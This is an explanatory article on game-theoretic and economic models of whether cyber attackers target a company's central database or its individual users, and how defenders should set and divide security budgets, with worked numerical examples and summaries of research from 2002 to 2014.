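# Attacking a central database or its individual users: game models of attack, defence and security budgets

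## The attacker's choice between a database and its users

Companies keep their customers' records in a central database. A thief can try to break into the database, or can trick customers one at a time into giving up access to their accounts. Breaking in is harder and riskier, but it may yield millions of records, while tricking a customer yields little. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to study this choice together with the defenders' choices. This is useful for planning defence, because money spent protecting one target may only lead the thief to attack the other.

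### What one break-in yields

On 7 and 8 February 2026, hackers entered a customer contact system holding the details of more than 6 million customers of Odido, a Dutch mobile phone carrier, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Carrier Odido Discloses Data Breach Impacting 6 Million*. An extortion attempt followed, and the data then appeared online in four batches on consecutive days. *Odido Data Breach*, an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public catalogue of leaked data, lists names, home addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers, dates of birth, customer service notes, and the numbers of passports, driving licences and identity cards. Unlike a password, a date of birth can't be changed, so it stays useful to a fraudster for life.

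Other databases are larger. iTnews' *Woolworths' group customer database breached* gives a figure of 14 million records for the retail group's database. Arghire (2026), in *Iris Plaza Breach May Have Exposed Data of 7.7 Million Customers*, reported that hackers may have taken the shopping platform's customer data from an external cloud service. A "central" database, then, need not sit on the company's own machines. Outside suppliers played some part in 48 percent of the breaches behind Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecoms company that covers more than 22,000 breaches. (Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, a test that the Iris Plaza case had not yet met in Arghire's account.)

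Phishing means tricking a person into giving up a login or other access, usually with a false message. Often the message leads to a fraudulent website that sends whatever the victim types to the attacker. *Designing a Mobile Game for Home Computer Users to Protect Against Phishing* (2016) describes such a site as having the look and feel of the real one. It also describes spear phishing, in which the attacker forges an email for one particular user or organisation.

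A rough calculation shows how much more a database break-in can yield than phishing the users. Keepnet, a company that sells security training, quotes from Verizon's full report a median click rate of 1.4 percent in simulated phishing by email and 2 percent by phone. Suppose a phisher emailed each of 6 million customers once. At 1.4 percent, about 84,000 would click, and fewer would go on to type in a password. A break-in on Odido's scale reaches about seventy times as many people. Simulations are only a loose guide to real campaigns, but the reason for the gap does not depend on the exact rate. Each phished customer has to make a separate mistake, but the same defences protect all the records in a database, so an attacker who gets past them can copy the millionth record with hardly more effort than the first.

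The hard part is getting past those defences, for which the attacker first needs a capability, meaning a working way into the database, such as an unrepaired software flaw. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that criminals were already exploiting, and that the median full repair took 43 days. Exploiting software flaws was also the most common way into organisations in the breaches Verizon studied, at 31 percent, against 16 percent for phishing and 13 percent for the abuse of logins. Those shares describe how intruders entered organisations, so they do not measure how often criminals choose to go after customers instead.

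Cui, Rosoff and John (2017), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attackers in a Three-Player Behavioral Game*, point out that an attacker who waits for a better moment may also waste a capability, because the administrator could repair the flaw or another attacker could use it first. They add that a failed attack on a database carries a heavier penalty than a failed attack on a user, because the crime is more serious and attracts more attention.

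### The attacker, the administrator and the user

The attacker can attack the database, attack users, or not attack. Cui and colleagues list criminals, businesses, terrorists, and foreign governments and militaries among the possible attackers. Most attackers want money. In Verizon's data, 98 percent of breaches at banks and insurers had a financial motive and 3 percent had an espionage motive (a breach can have more than one). In education, the figures are 78 and 21 percent. The distinction matters for any model that measures gains in money, because a spy who needs one diplomat's records has little use for 6 million others.

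The administrator, called "the defender" in some papers, sets security for the whole site, including the database. More protection costs more and makes the site harder for paying customers to use, so the administrator does not want as much of it as possible. Models often reduce the decision to a choice between standard and enhanced security. Enhanced security might require a code from the customer's phone at every login.

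Users set security only for their own accounts and mostly want to get into them quickly, so they tend to protect themselves less than an administrator would. A user can also undo an administrator's defences, for example by opening the spam folder and answering a phishing message that the email filter had kept out of the inbox. When the database itself is breached, careful users lose the same records as careless ones.

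A model with a single defender doesn't capture that the administrator and the user have different aims and powers, or that each bears some of the consequences of the other's actions.

### Average payoff and risk

A payoff is a number that stands for everything a player gains and loses from an outcome. If an attacker sells stolen records for 5 and has spent 3 on tools, the payoff is 2. The unit may be money or any scale on which the player prefers higher numbers. Choosing these numbers is a weakness of the method. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, lists the difficulty of quantifying risk, privacy and trust among the main obstacles.

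Since an attacker does not know in advance whether an attack will work, models use the expected value: the average payoff of a choice, each outcome weighted by its probability. For an attack on a single target, Iqbal and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

expected value = (1 − p) × reward − p × cost

where p is the probability that the target is protected when the attack comes. An invented example puts numbers to it. An attack on the database pays 10 with probability 0.3 and costs 2 otherwise. An attack on users pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

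| | Attack the database | Attack users |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10, with probability 0.3 | 2, with probability 0.8 |
| Failure | −2, with probability 0.7 | 0, with probability 0.2 |
| Expected value | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Standard deviation | 5.5 | 0.8 |

The two averages are equal, so an attacker who cares only about the average is indifferent and might as well toss a coin.

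Attacking the database is much riskier than attacking users. The standard deviation measures how widely payoffs scatter around their average. It is the square root of the sum of squared distances from the average, each weighted by its probability. A successful attack on the database yields 8.4 more than the average and a failed one 3.6 less, so the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 8.4² + 0.7 × 3.6²) = √30.24, or about 5.5. For users the distances are 0.4 and 1.6, so it is √(0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6²) = √0.64 = 0.8.

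A risk-averse attacker accepts a lower average payoff to avoid a bad outcome. Economists represent this with a utility curve that rises with the payoff but flattens, so each further unit of gain adds less utility. One simple curve adds 2 to every payoff, to avoid negative numbers, and takes the square root. On that curve, attacking the database has an expected utility of 0.3 × √12 + 0.7 × √0 = 1.04, and attacking users has 0.8 × √4 + 0.2 × √2 = 1.88. Not attacking has a certain payoff of zero and a utility of √2 = 1.41. This attacker therefore chooses users, and would rather not attack at all than attack the database.

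Where "do nothing" falls in that ranking depends on how sharply the curve flattens, but every risk-averse attacker prefers attacking users to attacking the database. The two attacks have the same average outcome, and both outcomes of the attack on users (0 and 2) lie between those of the attack on the database (−2 and 10). An attacker who enjoys a gamble picks the database.

Repetition weakens the effect. Over 100 independent attacks on the database, the standard deviation of the average payoff per attack falls from 5.5 to 0.55, so a gang that could make all 100 attempts would have little reason to mind the risk of any one. But an attacker whom the police catch after the third attempt can't make the other 97 to average out the risk.

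### When each side anticipates the other

The example assumed the probabilities. In practice they depend on what administrators and users do, and those people can work out what an attacker is likely to want, so the attacker faces a game rather than a decision under risk.

Suppose an administrator has one analyst, who can watch either the database or the users' login pages on a given night. The attacker gains nothing by attacking the watched target, 3 by attacking an unwatched database and 1 by attacking unwatched users. The administrator loses whatever the attacker gains. No fixed plan is stable. If the analyst always watches the database, the attacker does better to target the users. The administrator then does better to move the analyst to the login pages, but that makes the database the better target again.

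The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the analyst watches the database with probability q, the attacker expects 3 × (1 − q) from attacking the database and 1 × q from attacking users. These are equal when q is 3/4. Similarly, the administrator's expected loss is the same wherever the analyst sits when the attacker chooses the database with probability 1/4. At those probabilities, the attacker gains and the administrator loses 0.75 on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Such a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may randomise. In this equilibrium, the attacker chooses the more valuable database only a quarter of the time because the analyst usually watches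 it.

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Iqbal and colleagues use, two suspects get 3 each if both keep silent and 1 each if both confess. Both confessing is still the only equilibrium, because each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does. Defenders who each look after their own interest can similarly end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

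Iqbal and colleagues also raise two doubts about applying the concept to security. The first is that players are assumed to know all the possible moves, while some of the worst security failures come from moves that nobody anticipated. The second is that game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy means when a game is played only once. The meaning is clear enough for an analyst's rota over a hundred nights, but less clear for a single attack on a single company.

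In many real cases, the administrator installs defences first, and the attacker examines them before deciding. A game in which a leader (here the administrator) commits first and a follower (the attacker) responds is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist who described this behaviour among firms in 1934. To solve it, the leader works out the follower's best reply to each possible commitment, then picks the commitment that gives the leader the best result after that reply.

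An administrator can reduce losses by committing to a security policy before the attacker moves. Suppose that enhanced security costs the administrator 2 a day and stops any attack, while a successful attack under standard security costs the administrator 10. The attacker gains 5 by attacking under standard security and loses 1 by attacking under enhanced security. If both choose at once, in equilibrium the administrator uses enhanced security on five days out of six, the attacker attacks on one day out of five, and the administrator loses an average of 2 a day. If the administrator instead makes a verifiable commitment to use enhanced security on a random 85 percent of days, an attack has an average payoff of 0.15 × 5 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.10, so the attacker stays away. The administrator then spends an average of 0.85 × 2 = 1.70 a day. The saving of 0.30 comes from the attacker knowing the odds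 in advance, and it disappears if the attacker does not believe them or can find out which days have standard security.

### Deterrence and threat shifting

In that last example, the attacker is deterred and does not attack at all. Attackers may also respond to better protection by changing their plans. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012, calls this threat shifting and describes four forms: adversaries may delay an attack, choose a target with weaker protection, put more resources into the attack, or change their method. The change of target matters most for the choice between a database and its users. NIST warns that these responses are not always predictable, and that they depend on the benefit the attacker sees as well as on the safeguards.

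Cui and colleagues treat threat shifting as another form of deterrence, but the two are better kept apart because deterrence prevents an attack, while a shift only moves it to another target. The same security measure can produce either one, depending on the attacker. In the choice between 10 and 2, suppose that stricter login checks cut the success rate against users from 0.8 to 0.4 and add a cost of 1 to every attempt. An attack on users now gains 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6, an average of −0.2. The attacker who maximises the average turns to the database, which still offers 1.6. The risk-averse attacker with the square-root curve now values attacking users at 1.29, attacking the database at 1.04 and doing nothing at 1.41, and so gives up. An administrator who saw phishing fall after the new checks could not tell from that alone whether the company had become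 safer or its database was about to come under attack.

Whoever sets a security budget therefore needs to predict which target the attacker will choose, given what each target offers and how well others protect it. Game models are used to study this choice, then how to divide a limited amount of defence between the database and the accounts around it, and who should pay for that defence. The question of payment is difficult because the company decides how well to protect the database, but customers bear part of the loss if it is breached. The company may likewise bear part of the loss when customers guard their accounts poorly.

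## Security spending models of 2002 to 2009

The earliest economic models of security spending used a fixed probability that an attack would occur and succeed, and did not model the attacker. Between 2002 and 2009, researchers built separate models of a thief who weighs gain against risk and of several defenders who depend on one another, then combined the two. None of these models let the attacker choose between a database and its users, but later models of that choice reuse many of their parts.

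### Spending against a fixed threat

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. They write L for the loss the company faces, already reduced to allow for the chance that no attack comes. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. The breach-probability function, S(z, v), gives the probability that remains after the company spends z. The company wants the largest net benefit:

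net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar of security spending reduces the breach probability by less than the one before, and that no amount reduces it to zero. The company should therefore spend until the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is the first-order condition −∂S/∂z × L = 1.

The best level of spending depends on the shape of S, which nobody knows exactly. Gordon and Loeb tried two families of functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β set how much protection a dollar buys. They proved that for both families the best level is less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL.

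A hypothetical company with L of $10 million and v of 0.5 has an expected loss of $5 million. If S follows the second family with α = 1 and z in millions of dollars, each million spent halves the breach probability.

| Spending ($ million) | Breach probability | Expected loss ($ million) | Spending plus expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.50 | 3.50 |
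| 1.79 | 14.4% | 1.44 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 0.63 | 3.63 |

The first-order condition gives optimal spending of $1.79 million, which is 36 percent of the expected loss but only 18 percent of L. The optimum may also be far below the 37 percent ceiling. If v is 0.9 in the same family, each million cuts the breach probability by only a tenth. The first dollar then saves about 95 cents, so the company should spend nothing, even though its expected loss has risen to $9 million. This illustrates Gordon and Loeb's other main finding, that very vulnerable information can cost so much to protect that the money is better spent on moderately vulnerable information.

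*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, applies it to an imaginary appliance maker that divides its data into twenty sets and adds protection a million dollars at a time. A set worth $100 million gets $4 million of protection if its breach probability is 60 percent. By the same calculation, it gets only $3 million at 80 percent, because at that probability the first few million dollars provide most of the benefit.

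The 37 percent ceiling does not hold for every function. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the function v(1 − z/b)^k, in which spending b removes the threat completely. The best spending can then reach ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss, a share that approaches 50 percent as k falls towards 2. Willemson showed how to alter the function beyond the best spending level so that it meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. For k between 1 and 2, the function breaks the technical condition that its second derivative be continuous, and the share can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

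When k is near 1, each dollar spent on protection reduces the expected loss by almost the same amount, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too. A company that could remove an expected loss of $5 million evenly by spending $4.9 million should spend almost the whole $4.9 million. Hausken had earlier found functions that exceed the 37 percent ceiling, though they depart further from the original conditions, while the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov showed that the ceiling holds for a wide range of other functions. A budget-setter can use 37 percent as a rule of thumb where returns diminish steeply, but, as Willemson points out, there is no reason to assume that either of the original families of functions describes a real threat.

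L also covers only the company's own loss. If a breach would cost customers another $10 million in the worked example, a company that counted their loss would spend $2.79 million instead of $1.79 million. Gordon and Loeb later extended the model to include such costs to others.

A larger gap is that the attacker does not react to the company's spending. The probability of an attempt stays the same, so the calculation leaves out both the savings from deterrence and the losses from threat shifting.

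### What a way in is worth to a thief

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, started from the thief's accounts. Their thief finds an unreported flaw in a software package that many organisations use, and so obtains a capability that works against all of them. A "serial" thief robs one organisation after another until someone discovers and repairs the flaw. If every victim is alike, the capability is worth

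value = (s × loot − c × fine) / d

where s is the probability that a theft succeeds, c the probability of conviction, and d the probability that a theft exposes the flaw and leads to its repair. The top line is the average profit from one theft. Dividing by d multiplies it by the average number of thefts before the flaw is closed to the thief.

Suppose that the loot is $50,000, s is 0.8, c is 0.02, the fine is $500,000 and d is 0.1. One theft earns $40,000 − $10,000 = $30,000 on average, and the capability is worth $300,000 because the thief can expect to commit ten thefts. The attack is therefore profitable if finding the flaw costs $200,000. Each organisation might still think itself safe, because a single theft earns much less than that.

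Doubling d to 0.2 halves the value to $150,000, and the thief no longer has a reason to look for the flaw. Halving the success rate has a larger effect in this example, reducing the value to $100,000, because the expected fine stays the same. Schechter and Smith conclude that an organisation known for reporting what it learns about attacks is a less attractive victim. They cite an earlier burglary study that found fewer break-ins at homes whose occupants seemed likely to report them.

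A "parallel" thief automates the attack and hits many organisations at once, before anyone can distribute a repair. Each extra victim adds loot but also a risk of losing everything. If each victim adds one percentage point of risk, the expected loot from attacking n victims is n × (1 − 0.01n) times the loot from one. This is greatest at 50 victims, where it is 25 times the loot from one. If each victim adds two points, the best number of victims falls to 25 and the expected loot halves. Organisations that all buy the same defence keep the added risk low, because a thief who has beaten it once can expect to beat it everywhere.

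In Schechter and Smith's model, only the thief responds to incentives. They take the probabilities of success, discovery and conviction as given and examine how changes in them would affect the thief. They do not examine whether each organisation would choose to pay for those changes when many of the benefits go to other organisations.

### How separate efforts combine

In economics, free riding means leaving a shared task to others and still enjoying the result. Varian (2002), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, showed that who free-rides depends on how people's efforts combine. Under total effort, security depends on the sum of everyone's work. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest contribution, as when attackers can climb a wall at its lowest point. Under best shot, only the largest contribution counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

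In an invented two-person example, an administrator gains 16 and a user gains 4 if a shared login system stays secure. Each unit of effort reduces a person's payoff by 1, and x units keep the system secure with probability x/(1 + x). Acting alone, the administrator would choose 3 units of effort and the user would choose 1.

| How efforts combine | Administrator's effort | User's effort | Probability that the system stays secure | Effort that is best for the two together |
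|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3 | 0 | 75% | 3.5 in total (78%) |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.2 each (68%) |
| Best shot | 3 | 0 | 75% | 3.5 by one person (78%) |

Under total effort and best shot, the user free-rides. Once the administrator has done 3 units, a fourth would raise the probability from 75 to at most 80 percent, which is worth 0.2 to the user but costs 1. Under weakest link, neither can leave the work to the other, and the one who gains least for the cost sets the level for both. The user does 1 unit, so the administrator has no reason to do more. Any lower matching level is also an equilibrium, including no effort, though both prefer 1.

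This difference grows with the number of people. When some people find effort easier than others do, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very easy, which helps under total effort, and someone who finds it very hard, which hurts under weakest link. A site with millions of users is therefore hard to protect if one careless user can let an attacker into the whole system.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose the user in the total-effort example gains 9 instead of 4, and would do 2 units of work if the administrator did none. An administrator who moves first can then do nothing and expect 16 × 2/3 = 10.7, more than the 9 left after doing all the work. Security falls from 75 to 67 percent. Varian recommends that the person with less to gain relative to cost move first, so that the more motivated person cannot leave the work to them.

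Varian also considers who should pay when the system fails. Under total effort, the law can make whoever can prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. An administrator who had to cover the user's loss of 4 would act as if 20 were at stake and choose the best joint effort. This does not work in general under weakest link, where both have to act. Varian instead proposes a negligence rule, under which people pay only if their effort fell below a set standard.

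In a short closing section, Varian adds an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's. If the defender has the lower cost per unit of benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker has the lower cost per unit of benefit, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible.

### One attacker and many defenders

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) extends Varian's cases to any number of identical defenders and gives each a second option. Besides protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, a defender can buy self-insurance, which reduces the damage afterwards. The paper's example of self-insurance is a backup, which restores deleted records but does nothing about stolen ones. For leaked customer data, a closer equivalent would be a freeze on opening new credit. The model still represents the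 attacker only as a fixed probability of attack.

Under their version of total effort, each person in a group of N receives only 1/N of the protection they pay for. If the expected loss is 100 and full protection costs 5, nobody in a group of more than 20 has a selfish reason to protect, although everyone would be better off if all did. Under weakest link, a small doubt about whether others will protect can undo cooperation. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.1 percent chance of doing nothing, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will, and the others are then better off insuring themselves or doing nothing.

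Grossklags and colleagues also introduced a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected. Each defender wants to be slightly better protected than someone else, and at almost all levels of cost and loss the group spends more on protection than is best for it overall. The cheapest arrangement is to leave one target exposed and give the others a little protection. A decoy computer (a honeypot) can serve as the exposed target. This is a simple case of threat shifting, since much of the benefit each defender gets from protection comes from the attacker moving to someone else.

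Fultz and Grossklags (2009), in *Blue versus Red*, replaced the fixed probability with an attacker who decides how many defenders to attack and how hard. The attacker gains what the unprotected defenders lose, and each attack adds to the chance of a fine. Depending on the costs, the game has three main kinds of outcome:

- If protection costs more than the possible loss, or more than self-insurance, the attacker attacks with full force, and defenders insure themselves or bear the loss.
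- If the expected fine is greater than anything the attacker could steal, there is no attack, and defenders need no protection.
- In between, some games have an interior equilibrium, in which the attacker is active but restrained and defenders protect themselves only in part.

In the interior equilibrium with one attacker and one defender, the defender blocks attacks with probability 1 − (expected fine/loss), and the attacker's level of attack is (cost of full protection/loss). If the loss is 10, full protection costs 2 and the expected fine is 1, the defender blocks 90 percent of attacks and the attack level is 0.2. Fultz and Grossklags describe this level as the force of the attack, but the result is stable only if it is a frequency. The attacker's gain rises with force and the fine does not, so anyone who attacks at all does best to use full force. Attacking at full force one time in five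 fits the formula because each attack has an average payoff of 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0, and the defender's last unit of protection saves exactly what it costs.

When many defenders have the same level of protection, the attacker attacks all of them or none. Loot grows in proportion to the number of victims, but the probability of a fine cannot rise above 1. Suppose each victim yields 1, the attacker has a 2 percent chance of being caught for each attack, and the fine is 100. Attacking 10 people loses 8.3 on average, while attacking 200 gains about 102. A penalty that deters small thefts may fail to deter a very large one, unless it grows with the number of victims.

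The result changes in the weakest-target game if defenders can block an attack by protecting themselves. The attacker then does better by targeting fewer victims, because a wider attack would push everyone into full protection. Rival attackers can also make attacks harder for one another by provoking better defences. Fultz and Grossklags suggest that this could explain why some malicious programs repair security holes on an infected computer or remove competitors, as the Netsky email virus did when it deleted the Mydoom virus.

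Fultz and Grossklags treat all defenders as identical and give them the same powers, so nobody in the model has an administrator's control over the whole site. They also leave out the cost of finding a way in, which may be the largest cost of attacking a database.

### Helping users or punishing attackers

Heavier punishment does not always reduce losses, because defenders may relax when they expect fewer attacks. In the one-against-one example, doubling the expected fine from 1 to 2 lowers the defender's protection from 90 to 80 percent and leaves the attack frequency at one in five. The average loss from successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.4, though the defender saves the same 0.2 on protection. Halving the cost of protection, by contrast, halves both the attack frequency and the average loss. The attacks stop only if the expected fine exceeds 10, the value of the loot.

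Png, Tang and Wang (2006), in *Hackers, Users, Information Security*, studied this feedback among many software users and one hacker. Users choose how much effort to put into repairing flaws, and the hacker puts in more effort when more users are vulnerable. One user's precautions make hacking less rewarding, which protects the others and lets them do less. Making repairs easier encourages users to take more care, but the resulting fall in hacking gives them less reason to. Png and colleagues found that easier repairs improve overall security when repairs were difficult to begin with, but can reduce it when they were already easy.

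They compared their predictions with what happened after August 2004, when Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a Windows update that made protection easier. Between 2004 and 2005, the share of American home users with a properly configured firewall rose from 28 to 56 percent, while the share with anti-virus software fell from 85 to 83 percent. Average daily attacks on internet-linked computers fell from 78 in the first half of 2004 to 57 in the first half of 2005. This drop fits the model but is weak evidence for it, since there was no comparison group and much else could have changed in a year.

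Png and Wang (2009), in *Information Security*, compared helping users take precautions with enforcement against attackers, for both mass attacks and attacks on chosen users. Helping users reduced their expected loss in both cases. Enforcement could raise or lower it, depending on whether deterrence outweighed the drop in users' care. Help was more effective when the costs of precautions and attacks were low. Against targeted attacks, help worked better for users who placed a high value on security, and enforcement worked better for those who placed a low value on it.

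Png and Wang had presented an earlier version at a conference in Hawaii in January of the same year. In that version, they reached the opposite ranking and found enforcement the better all-round policy, because easier precautions also attract more users, which gives an attacker more people to harm. Making an online service safer to use may similarly raise total losses by attracting more customers, even while the risk to each one falls.

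## Models of 2007 to 2014 in which attackers choose their targets

If an attacker sees the defences before choosing a target, the defender has to allow for threat shifting. It therefore can't set each target's budget separately, unlike the company in Gordon and Loeb's model. Between 2007 and 2014, researchers studied how to divide protection among targets against such an attacker, which victims are worth an attacker's effort, and what happens when both sides spread their resources over many targets at once.

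### Dividing limited protection

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a probability of protecting each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the protection will be on a particular day, and attacks the target with the highest expected value. For each target, the attacker uses the formula that Iqbal and colleagues give for a single one. The defender has a matching formula for losses:

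defender's loss at target i = (1 − pᵢ) × loss if unprotectedᵢ + pᵢ × loss if protectedᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that protection is in place at target i. The defender should protect only the most attractive target until it is worth no more to the attacker than the second. Further protection should go to both, in proportions that keep them equally attractive, until they are worth no more than the third, and so on. If one target stayed more attractive than the rest, the attacker would choose it, and the defender could do better by moving some protection there.

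Suppose an attacker who targets the database gains 10 if it is unprotected and loses 2 if it is protected, while one who targets users gains 2 if they are unprotected and nothing if they are protected. The administrator has one analyst, who can protect only one target at a time. If the analyst protects the database with probability p and users the rest of the time, the attacker expects 10 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 10 − 12p from the database and 2p from users. The two are equal when p is 10/14. In equilibrium, the analyst therefore protects the database about 71 percent of the time and users about 29 percent, and the attacker expects about 1.43 from either target.

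The same rule gives the best division for other amounts of protection:

| Units of protection | Database | Users | Attacker's value of the database | Attacker's value of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.67 | 67% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1.5 | 79% | 71% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1.83 | 83% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two-thirds of a unit goes entirely to the database, and most of the rest goes to users. Each percentage point of protection takes 0.12 off the attacker's value of the database but only 0.02 off the value of users, so it takes six points on users to match one on the database. At 1.83 units, the attacker no longer gains from attacking. Users need full protection then only because the attacker loses nothing when an attack on them fails. If the attacker lost 1 for each failure, protecting users two-thirds of the time would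 be enough, and 1.5 units would deter any attack.

Targets that are equally attractive to the attacker may expose the administrator to very different losses. Suppose a successful break-in to the database costs the company 50 and a successful attack on users costs it 2. With a split of 71 and 29 percent, the expected loss is 14.3 if the attacker picks the database and 1.4 if the attacker picks users. Moving the split to 72 and 28 percent makes users slightly more attractive (1.44 against 1.36), so the attacker picks them instead of the database.

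Tuning protection this finely requires knowing the attacker's payoffs accurately. If the database is really worth 11 to the attacker, attacking it yields 1.64 at 72 percent protection, and the attacker chooses it. Protecting it 74 percent of the time would allow for that error.

### When the attacker's values are unknown

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who does not know how much the attacker values each location. The attacker sees the defences and then chooses one location to attack. Bier and colleagues found that the defender should sometimes leave a location undefended, even when protecting it would be free, because an undefended target can draw the attacker away from a more important one.

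Free protection can do harm, as an invented example shows. An administrator would lose 10 from a break-in to the database and 1 from a successful attack on users. An attack on the database has a 30 percent chance of success and gains the attacker 10 if it succeeds, so its expected value to the attacker is 3. The administrator does not know what the users' accounts are worth to the attacker and thinks all values from 0 to 6 are equally likely.

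If attacks on users always succeed, the attacker prefers users whenever their accounts are worth more than 3, which is half the time. The administrator's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If a free measure stopped half of all attacks on users, an attack on users would have an expected value of at most 3, so the attacker would always choose the database and the administrator's expected loss would rise to 3.

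The result holds only if attacks on users do little damage. If each attack caused a loss of 5 instead of 1, leaving the accounts open would lead to an average loss of 4, and the free measure would be worth having. A company that ignores its customers' losses from phishing could therefore leave them exposed when it should protect them.

Bier and colleagues also found that one central defender does better than separate defenders, who ignore the attacks that their own protection diverts elsewhere. As in the earlier example of a verifiable commitment, the defender does better by making public how it divides its protection than by keeping this secret.

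### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

These models leave out the cost of reaching each victim, which matters a great deal when the targets are millions of people. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asked why only a small fraction of nearly two billion internet users seemed to be harmed each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. Herley's explanation starts with how an attacker's costs grow.

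In a scalable attack, such as bulk phishing, doubling the number of people attacked much less than doubles the cost. Once the equipment is in place, sending 10 million emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) explained in a report of Herley's talk. In a non-scalable attack, such as phishing with a message researched for one person, doubling the number of people doubles the cost. The reward has the same formula for both:

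reward = N × Y × V

N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share who fall for the attack), and V is the average value taken from each victim. Profit is reward minus cost. Doubling N doubles the profit from a non-scalable attack but more than doubles the profit from a scalable one, so a mass attacker with a profitable method should attack everyone.

The difference in reach is enormous. Herley uses a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only just covered its costs, the same money would pay for an hour's work at the minimum wage on each of 386 people. The mass attacker therefore reaches about 900,000 times as many people for the same cost. To match the mass attacker's reward, the targeted attacker needs

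(Yₜ / Yₘ) × (Vₜ / Vₘ) ≥ Nₘ / Nₜ

where t stands for targeted and m for mass. If the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker who takes 1,000 times as much from each victim still needs ten times the yield.

In an experiment that Herley cites, 72 percent of people fell for a personalised phishing email, 4.5 times as many as the 16 percent who fell for a generic one. An attacker with that success rate would still need to take about 22,000 times as much from each victim to match the income of a mass attacker who reaches 100,000 times as many people.

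However, 16 percent is a high yield for a mass attack. Herley also quotes a yield of about four infections per million messages for real greeting-card spam, and 72 percent is nearly 190,000 times that. Herley accepts that a higher yield alone might sometimes make up the difference for a targeted attacker, but expects the advantage to shrink because mass attackers flood the market with whatever they steal, which lowers its price, while the cost of researching each victim stays the same.

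Mass attackers also cannot afford much research of their own. The spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so even a 4.5-fold rise in yield would justify spending only two or three thousandths of a cent more on each. The division between the two kinds of attack therefore depends on technology, since anyone who could automate the research would have both the reach of a mass attack and the yield of a targeted one.

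Without such automation, the targeted attacker has to find people worth far more than average. Herley argues that this is possible only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can see who they are. Wealth is concentrated in this way. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 percent, though household surveys suggest a larger minority.

Suppose 10 users in 1,000 have $10,000 to steal and the rest have $100. A targeted attack costs $500 and works half the time. On average, an attacker who picks users at random loses about $400 per attempt, because the average user has only $199, while one who attacks only the 10 richest gains $4,500.

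The attacker usually has only rough signs of who is rich. In this example, the attacks break even if one in eleven of the chosen targets is rich. To achieve this, a sign must be about ten times as common among rich users as among others. It would have to be about 1,000 times as common if only one user in 10,000 were rich.

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* compares finding valuable victims to medical screening. Even after decades of work and millions of examples, mammograms flag 94 percent of cancers and 6.5 percent of healthy cases, a ratio of only 14.5. An attacker who can't do much better will leave most valuable victims alone, because finding them costs more than they would yield. On this account, many people escape targeted attacks because targeting them is unprofitable, whether or not they are well protected.

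### Why careless users often escape

Mass attackers have no need to pick out individuals, but they do need a method that pays on average. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that such attackers face the combined efforts of all users and not the efforts of the weakest one. Their formula for the profit from an attack method amounts to

profit = (1 − b) × Σ (chance that user i falls for it × gain from user i) − cost of attacking all N users

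where b is the chance that a bank or website stops the fraud, and Σ means adding up over all users. Someone who wants to rob one particular person will look for that person's weakest point. A mass attacker can't afford to do this for each of a million people, and has to choose one method for them all.

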